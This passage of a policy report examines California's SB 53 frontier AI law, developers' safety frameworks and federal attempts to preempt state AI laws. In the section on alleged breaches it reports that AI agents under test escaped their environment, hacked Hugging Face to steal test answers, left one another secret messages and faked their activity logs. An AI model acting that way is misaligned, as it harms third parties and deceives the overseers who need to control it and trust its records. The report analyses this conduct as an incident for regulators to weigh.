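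Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later it revised its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. It explained this change at length, but Zhu found that the explanation did not mention 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of the 27 moved commitments on security audits into the compliance document, where the wording is vaguer but the state can now enforce it.

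Where the two documents overlap, Anthropic seems to change the voluntary policy first and then update the compliance document to match. In July 2026 it did this with the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to the compliance document, which SB 53 does not require, but it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

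### California, Europe or habit?

Every developer in the table had published a framework by February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, though xAI's was a draft. The fact that they still publish frameworks is therefore almost no evidence that California changed their behaviour.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers for a safety framework, and gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. By July 2025 OpenAI had committed to the code, Microsoft seemed likely to sign, and Meta had refused, according to PPC Land. Anthropic announced that month that it intended to sign. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) published a template framework for developers that drew mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53.

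OpenAI's document draws on both California's law and the EU code. It counts a risk as severe if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, the same figures California uses. It also covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, a category from the EU code that falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic added the same category to its compliance document in March 2026.

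The EU code and California's law do differ in places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories of the EU code supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California makes developers publish theirs and cover models that they use only internally. If a company had shown its framework only to European officials and then published it in January 2026, California's law would be the obvious reason. But all six companies had already published theirs by then.

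xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the best evidence of a California effect. It replaced its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect. The new title used the statute's own term, and xAI (2025) declared that the document complied with California's act. Zhu counted five new commitments, three stronger ones and one weaker one. These changes are modest, but their timing and wording point to California.

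Meta's case is less clear. It rejected the EU code, so its 57 new commitments might be a response more to California than to Europe. But Meta still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way, and it published its revision three months after SB 53 took effect.

Better evidence could come from a developer that trains models above California's threshold, sells nothing in Europe and had no framework before 2026. A commitment that a company dropped from its voluntary policy but kept in its compliance document would also help, since the law would be the most likely reason to keep it. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may be easier to study, because neither California nor New York requires them. If a court struck down SB 53 and developers left their frameworks unchanged, habit or European law would better explain them. For now, California seems to have changed the legal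 force of these documents more than their content.

### Alleged breaches and missing reports

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with that rating. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

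OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was unclear. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

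The dispute was about what OpenAI meant by its own wording, and a state prosecutor would have to win that argument to collect a fine of at most $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. There is no evidence that the complaint caused the change, but a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework would now be harder to bring.

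xAI may have a simpler problem. Zhu found 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision and no published explanation for any of them. If xAI never published a justification, it probably breached the duty to do so within 30 days, although SB 53 does not define a material modification.

Over the summer, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when AI agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may have had no duty to report this. Because the hack injured nobody, OpenAI had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to provoke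 it, and it had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

On August 10 an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The new findings make deception much easier to prove, although lawyers could still argue about whether the hack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

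The number of incidents developers have reported is not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

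The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta then revealed similar breakouts, and none of these events triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so their laws probably wouldn't cover such events either, unless New York's new office uses its power to ask for more.

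### Would a developer leave?

AI companies have withheld products from Europe several times. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence features there until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users its Llama models that can interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. At the time, it was in dispute with regulators over training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts.

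All three companies objected to privacy or competition rules, not to a duty to publish a safety framework. They could also avoid the rules by withholding a product from users in one region. Two of the delays lasted less than a year after the American launch. AT&T's withdrawal from New York was also temporary.

Blocking Californian users would be a poor way to avoid SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, not by where its customers live, so a company that did this might still have to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and to escape the state's authority they might have to move their offices and persuade their researchers to relocate.

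Developers would also gain very little by leaving California, which has nearly 12 percent of the American population. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, all of it from the United States and spread evenly by population, would lose almost $60 million a year, nearly sixty times the maximum fine. It would still have to publish a framework for New York from 2027 and for Illinois from 2028, because the Illinois law delays that duty by a year. Blocking users in New York would be technically easier, but a developer that already complies with California's law would avoid only some fees, paperwork and shorter reporting deadlines.

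Developers do not seem to want to leave. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the hack it has asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI gives up little by supporting SB 53 as long as the law mainly requires disclosure.

Developers would have less reason to follow a cap on AI that designs its successors everywhere, because it could slow their most valuable research while competitors elsewhere continued. They can train models in other states, where some of their largest data centres already are. If a cap applied only to work done in California, a developer could move the work and keep its Californian customers, but if it applied to any company doing business in the state, the developer would have to choose between its research and one of its largest markets.

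## Can the federal government override state AI laws without a new statute?

The leading AI developers have largely accepted California's safety law, but President Trump wants a light national standard in place of state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against those laws until Congress does. The agencies can use only older statutes and the Constitution. A year later, none of them appears to have displaced a state's frontier AI law. Colorado replaced the law the administration attacked hardest, but no court had ordered it to.

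### What the order told agencies to do

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and argued that some states regulate beyond their borders. He singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results". The table shows what he told each agency to do.

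| Tool | Agency | Deadline | Direct effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | None until a court rules |
| List of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | None |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | None, but the state may lose money |
| Conditions on other grants | All agencies | None | The state may have to promise not to enforce its law |
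| Federal disclosure standard for AI models | FCC | Opens within 90 days of the Commerce list | Would displace conflicting state laws if the FCC had the authority |
| Statement on altered AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | None |

The Attorney General set up the task force a day early, in a memo to all Justice Department staff titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt them, or they are otherwise unlawful. The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. According to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, the department created another AI task force in November 2026, but that group coordinates its criminal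 and civil enforcement involving AI.

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force, but a law on it can become a target for the task force and can cost its state broadband money. Trump told the department to include, at a minimum, laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures. SB 53 does not regulate model outputs, so the disclosure category is the bigger threat to it.

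Grant conditions leave a state's law valid and let the state choose between enforcing it and taking the money. Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold from states on the list any broadband money not meant for building networks. He also asked every agency whether it could require states to sign a binding promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive a grant, much as the broadband programme already does for net neutrality. If a state signs, no court has to decide whether the federal government could have overridden its law.

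The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the grant. An agency that adds a condition Congress never wrote has a weaker legal case. Trump tried to establish the connection to the grant's purpose by having the Commerce Department explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. It is hard to see how publishing an AI safety framework would slow rural broadband construction.

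### Why the FCC has even less power over AI than over broadband

Trump had already asked the FCC, in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, to consider whether state AI rules interfere with its work. Brendan Carr, the agency's chairman, replied that Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC act when a state law blocks "modern infrastructure". He pointed to a planned inquiry into state and local barriers to wired networks, which the FCC opened that September. Twenty-three state attorneys general told the agency that it had no power to preempt state AI laws. An inquiry only collects comments, so nobody can test Carr's theory in court until the FCC issues a rule or a ruling.

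Under *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit's 2019 decision on net neutrality, an agency can preempt state law only on a subject that Congress has given it power to regulate. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supported net neutrality, examines the FCC's possible sources of power and finds that none covers AI.

Section 253 bars state laws that prevent a company from providing a "telecommunications service", and it does not contain the phrase "modern infrastructure". AI developers don't provide a telecommunications service, and since the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling, even the broadband connection that carries a chatbot's answers doesn't count as one. Section 253 might block a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI it needed to run its network, but it does not block a law that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

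The FCC could try to use its ancillary authority, the limited power it has under Title I. Public Knowledge cites two cases in which the D.C. Circuit refused to extend this power. In the first, about a rule requiring copy protection in television sets, the court held that the FCC's jurisdiction does not cover what happens before or after a transmission. In the second, it held that the FCC's general power over broadcasters did not let it require them to add spoken descriptions to programmes. The first ruling suggests that this authority would not cover testing AI models for dangerous abilities, because developers do that long before anyone transmits a model's answers.

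The remaining provision directs the FCC to encourage broadband deployment. The FCC decided in 2018 that this was only a statement of policy. Even if it is more than that, it does not mention preemption. The FCC relied on it in 2015 to override state limits on city-owned broadband networks, but the Sixth Circuit rejected the attempt.

The best arguments that the FCC can preempt state AI laws appear in Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* Spiwak, who runs the Phoenix Center, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, wants the federal government to override those laws. But he calls it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could do so under the present statute.

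Two rulings on internet telephone service by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, are useful precedents for the FCC. In 2007 the court let the FCC displace Minnesota's rules, partly because nobody could practically separate calls within the state from other calls. In 2018 it held that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. If a chatbot is an information service, that reasoning could cover every state AI law.

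Those rulings do not bind the courts that matter most here. The Second and Ninth Circuits, which cover New York and California, have rejected the same reasoning for broadband, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, took no part in those cases. When the Supreme Court declined to review the 2018 ruling, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating counts as "law" that can override a state's. Public Knowledge also questions whether AI is an information service. The statute requires such a service to reach users "via telecommunications", and broadband no longer qualifies.

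In his *Mozilla* dissent, which Spiwak also describes, Judge Williams inferred a power to preempt from the FCC's power to choose between Title I and Title II for broadband. This was a strong argument in 2019, but it doesn't transfer well to AI because the FCC has never had such a choice to make about AI models. The *Mozilla* majority left the agency free to show that a particular state law undermines its 2018 order, but that order is about broadband, so a state AI law would have to obstruct broadband regulation to conflict with it.

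The disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider has the same problem. It would compete with SB 53 more directly than the order's other tools, because it would set federal rules on what AI developers must report. But the FCC would first have to show that Congress has authorized it to require any reporting from them.

Opponents of regulation have reason to hope the FCC never succeeds in preempting state AI laws. To do so, it would have to establish that it has authority over AI, and a later FCC could use that authority to write strict rules of its own. Spiwak warns of "a vast expansion" of the agency's powers. Broadband companies faced the same tradeoff over Title II.

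### Colorado's law and the suit that no judge decided

Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed Colorado's 2024 law against AI discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and he asked legislators to amend it before it took effect. They could not agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026. About two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when a state may treat people differently because of traits such as race or sex. It did not announce any claim that federal law preempted the statute.

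The department's argument had two parts. First, the law covered unintentional discrimination, meaning outcomes that are worse for one group even if nobody intended that. If a hiring tool shortlisted 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women because it marked down gaps in employment, the developer might have to change the tool to narrow the difference. In the department's view, that would mean the state was making companies adjust decisions according to race or sex. Second, the law exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", so it permitted some unequal treatment that it otherwise banned.

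If the first part is right and Colorado's duty was unconstitutional, the federal restriction on unintentional discrimination in employment might be too. That restriction dates from a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The objection to the exemption was stronger, because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But a court could have removed the exemption and left the rest of the law in force.

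No judge ruled on either part. In May 2026 the legislature repealed the law and passed a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) describe the new law in a joint filing to the FTC. Developers must give documentation to the companies that use their systems, and those companies must notify people affected by important decisions. The law relies on existing civil rights statutes to address discrimination. It sets out how courts should divide blame between a developer and its customer, and limits the developer's share to uses it intended, marketed or otherwise supported.

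The administration got much of what it wanted without winning a case, but the timing does not show that federal pressure was the reason. Colorado's governor had wanted changes for two years, businesses across the state had lobbied for them, and legislators had to act before June 30 or the old law would take effect. The lawsuit gave them another reason to agree quickly on a replacement. Without it, they might have postponed the law again or passed a slightly stronger replacement.

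Pressure worked less well where a state's government and the regulated companies both supported the law. New York finished its frontier law in March 2026, three months after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter one that July. California's governor has since proposed strengthening SB 53. When the Justice Department sued California over net neutrality in 2018, the state delayed enforcement but kept its law. Colorado's first AI law, by contrast, had opponents in the state who could use a federal lawsuit to argue for what they already wanted.

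Colorado's rewrite of its AI law did not end the dispute with Washington either, which gives other states less reason to rewrite theirs. In July the FTC made Colorado the main example in its own case against state AI laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of that case, but the agency also objected to the replacement.

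### The FTC's argument about accuracy

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump gave the agency until March 2026 to explain when that ban preempts state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) published a proposed statement in July, by a 2-0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

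Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that meet users' goals. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving people. It can avoid this by disclosing the goal prominently and persistently, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Mistakes caused by a model's technical limits do not count as deception. Complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and the FTC says that federal law preempts state laws that require deception.

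In the hiring example, an employer buys the tool expecting it to rank applicants by how well they will do the job. If the developer changes the ranking to comply with Colorado law without telling the employer, the FTC could treat the change as deceptive. The change would not necessarily make the tool less accurate, though. If employment gaps are weak predictors of performance, ignoring them may improve the ranking.

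Unlike the FCC, the FTC has power over the subject at issue, deception, because Section 5 applies to most businesses, including AI developers. But it has difficulty finding a state law that conflicts with that power. The developer in the example can obey both governments by telling the employer what it changed. Moriarty (2026), who advised the FTC's previous chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposal itself accepts disclosure as a cure, which rules out any claim that companies cannot obey both laws.

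The agency therefore needs the looser form of conflict preemption, in which a state law obstructs the purposes of a federal one. Arnold & Porter offers a version of this argument, that Colorado's law might push developers into many small changes they cannot fully explain to customers, which would make deception more likely. But the FTC barely develops the point. It wrote that federal law preempts state law "to the extent it conflicts", which is true of every federal law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he represented Virginia in court, as Moriarty notes.

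A policy statement is also a poor tool for preemption, because it only announces how an agency reads the law. In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement of net neutrality principles, which it later enforced against Comcast for interfering with customers' file sharing. The D.C. Circuit threw out the enforcement order in 2010 because statements of policy "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The three groups cite the case and argue that even a formal FTC rule would fail, because Congress never clearly gave the FTC power to set standards for the output of AI systems.

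The Supreme Court has rejected a more plausible claim of FTC preemption. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), Maine smokers sued a cigarette maker under state law over its advertising of "light" cigarettes. The company argued that the FTC's decades of involvement in tar and nicotine claims barred such suits. The federal government told the Court that this involvement did not bar them, and the Court agreed. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* adds that Section 5 neither expressly displaces state law nor occupies the field of consumer protection, in which every state has its own laws.

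General state bans on unfair and deceptive practices would survive even if the federal government defeated every state statute written specifically for AI. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general relied on such bans to sue OpenAI in their own states' courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

Some supporters of a national AI law also dislike the FTC's plan. The R Street Institute agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that the state laws are a growing burden, but it warns that the agency could end up policing speech. It wants Congress to set the national rules.

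The FTC has almost nothing to object to in SB 53. The law does not require developers to change what a model tells users, and it bans them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that obeys it is less likely to violate Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Does a disclosure law burden interstate commerce?

The executive order also lists constitutional objections that do not depend on any agency's powers. One is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. As R Street describes the complaint, developers cannot build fifty versions of a model, so a large state's rules can become national ones.

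The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, and producers said the law would force farms across the country to change. The justices all agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere, as many ordinary state laws do. The Constitution most strictly forbids discrimination, such as favouring a state's own producers over outsiders. SB 53 applies the same duties to every developer above its thresholds, and most of the leading ones have their headquarters in California.

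A challenger could still ask a court to weigh the burden on commerce against the law's local benefits. The pork producers lost on this argument too, but only by five votes to four, and the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Six of the nine thought courts should keep doing this weighing in at least some cases, so the argument is still open in principle. SB 53's burden is small because the large developers had published frameworks before it passed and it does not tell them how to build their models. Its benefit is that Californians get information about risks that could hurt them as much as anyone.

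One difference between SB 53 and the pork law could help a challenger. The pork law governed sales in California, so a farm could avoid it by selling elsewhere, but SB 53 defines a developer by the model it has trained, with no mention of customers. If California tried to fine a company with no offices, staff or users in the state, the company would have a strong case, because the Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate outsiders with no connection to the state. No leading American developer fits that description, and a court could simply refuse to apply the law to a company that did.

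California's November proposals are more vulnerable to legal challenge. An order to shut down a model would stop people in Texas from using it, and a limit on using AI to design new models could restrict research in other states. These measures would burden commerce far more than a requirement to publish a document, so California would need stronger evidence of their benefits.

### Does it compel speech?

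The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product if the requirement is not too burdensome. Otherwise, the requirement usually has to meet a much stricter test.

The parts of SB 53 fall at different points on this scale. A new model's intended uses and release details are close to the sort of facts that *Zauderer* covers. A frontier framework is less plainly factual, but it states the company's own policies in its own words. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make a similar argument about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They think a state could probably require companies to publish these prompts, because the text already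 exists and publishing it does not make a company take a side in a public debate.

Summaries of a developer's risk assessments are the most vulnerable part, because writing them requires a company to judge how dangerous its own product is. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found two similar California requirements probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. One made online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The other made social media companies explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

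California could answer that those laws concerned lawful speech the state disliked, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a system. A statement that a model cannot help someone make a nerve agent is a technical finding, even if experts dispute it. The question remains open, since no court has ruled on how much scientific uncertainty a "factual" disclosure can contain.

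SB 53 is probably safer in court because it requires so little. The three groups think that forcing companies to publish benchmark scores today would raise First Amendment problems, since researchers disagree about what many benchmarks measure. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a scale of danger. If California added standard tests or made developers rate their models on an official scale, the law would be stronger on safety but harder to defend in court.

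These theories also need a plaintiff. The right not to speak belongs to the developers, and none of the leading ones appears to have sued over SB 53. In Colorado, xAI sued first, and the Justice Department then joined under a federal civil rights law that lets the Attorney General intervene in private suits about equal protection on grounds such as race or sex. That may be why the department chose an equal protection claim. SB 53 does not treat anyone differently by race or sex, so the department would need another legal basis for going to court.

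### Federal power over the models themselves

The federal government has a power over AI that it lacked over broadband after 2018. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to restrict technology exports for national security reasons, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare described the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the release of a model that summer at the government's request.

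Trump had signed an executive order that month for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government early access to top models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that it creates a licensing system in practice. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

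The Commerce Department would not face the obstacle the FCC faced in *Mozilla*, because Congress did delegate this power. But federal power over a model does not preempt every state law about its developer. A court would still have to find a conflict between a specific federal action and a specific state duty. When a federal order required Anthropic to withdraw its models, SB 53 did not require the company to keep offering them, and its duties under that law to maintain a framework and protect whistleblowers did not interfere with the order.

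A conflict over secrecy is easier to imagine. Suppose federal officials ordered a developer to keep a newly discovered weakness secret while SB 53 required the company to report it to California within 15 days. A valid federal order would override the duty to report that weakness. California has reduced this risk by letting developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and by keeping incident reports confidential.

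The administration's best precedent for broader preemption is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then gave the president flexible power to impose and lift sanctions on that country. The Supreme Court struck down the state law because it took away bargaining power that Congress had meant the president to have. By analogy, if a president uses export controls to decide which models may be released and when, a state's own limits could disrupt that choice.

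The analogy fits SB 53 badly, since requiring developers to publish safety policies doesn't take any option away from the president. It would fit a California shutdown order better, particularly if federal agencies relied on the model or had just allowed its release. Even then, California could reply that Congress's statute covers exports and doesn't govern how states protect people at home. And as long as the federal review is voluntary, passing it doesn't give a developer a federal licence that a state could contradict.

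## What would a federal AI statute do to the state laws?

Unlike the FCC and the FTC, Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, but a year and a half of attempts has not displaced any. The first attempts would have stopped states from regulating AI and given developers no federal rules to follow. Later bills combined federal safety duties with preemption of state laws on the same subjects. The three leading proposals in December 2026 would create federal duties and leave stricter state laws in force.

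### A ban with no federal rule behind it

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by one vote. A clause in the bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The clause exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and it put no duties on AI companies.

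In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have had to pause their AI laws to share in $500 million of new broadband funding. He tied it to funding to fit the budget procedure that let Republicans pass the bill without Democratic votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then rejected it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

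That autumn Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December without publishing a text, and Trump signed his executive order the following week. The order also directed his advisers to recommend a preemption bill to Congress.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress keep states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy, responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the executive order so that states would not lose federal money over their AI laws, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

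### Why Congress cannot simply tell states to stop

A bare ban on state AI laws might also be unconstitutional. In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey later repealed part of its own betting ban, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), seven Supreme Court justices agreed that the federal ban was unconstitutional because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them to.

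Many valid preemption clauses also read like orders to states, including the 1978 ban on state airline rules. The Court explained that such a clause is valid if Congress is using one of its constitutional powers and the clause is best read as regulating private parties. The airline clause passes because it gives airlines a right to set their prices subject only to federal limits. The betting statute gave private parties no rights or duties, so it regulated only the states.

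Supporters of the 2025 moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a right to operate free of state rules, similar to the one airlines have. But a federal regulator still oversaw airlines on safety and much else, while the moratorium came with no federal AI rules. No court had to decide the question because the clause never became law. Cruz's version largely avoided the problem by offering states money instead of commanding them.

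*Murphy* therefore gives supporters of preemption a legal reason, as well as a political one, to include federal duties for developers, though it does not require those duties to be strict.

### The three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require, with fines of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft also provided for outside audits and banned retaliation against whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which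 would run the audit system.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate model development for three years. Trahan's office said this would displace California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content. It said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

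The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". However, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed it too. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption.

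### The FRONTIER Act's permanent ceiling

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would impose more duties on developers as they grow.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
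| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous review by a licensed verification organisation |

These duties are stricter than SB 53's. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, while California lets developers choose their own standards. The licensed reviewers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a company keeps its promises. A startup that spends billions before it earns much would count as large under the federal bill but not under any of the state laws.

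The bill also counts more events as incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would qualify even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, which California's law did not clearly require.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A developer could challenge a final order in court, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

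In exchange, the bill would put a ceiling on state regulation, with no end date. No state could "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

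The text is less clear than the summary. The three state laws would survive if "new" means obligations created after the bill becomes law, but not if it means obligations beyond the federal ones. The ban on enforcing state laws, as well as adopting them, supports the second reading, though courts give a statute's wording more weight than a sponsor's explanation.

The incident-reporting part of the clause is also broader than the federal duty. It covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety feature, and it applies to developers of any size. A state might therefore be unable to require the maker of a hospital's diagnostic system to report dangerous failures, even though the bill would not require that company to report them to federal officials. ARI raised this concern about patients and consumers. A challenge under *Murphy* would be strongest on this point,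 because the bill would forbid state rules for companies that it does not regulate.

In other respects the clause is narrower than it looks. It does not mention whistleblowers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for them. The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois would therefore probably survive. A state safety standard or shutdown order of the kind California proposed in November might also survive, since neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the careful procedure Congress set for federal ones.

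ARI's most practical objection was that the bill's ceiling on state laws would take effect immediately, while the duties it created would start later. Had the bill become law on January 1, 2027, the state laws would, on the sponsors' reading, have lost their force that day. The federal office would have had until June 30 to set up a way to report incidents, and developers until January 2028 to publish frameworks. Very large developers would not have needed a licensed reviewer until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take clients.

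### One incident under a freeze, a ceiling and a floor

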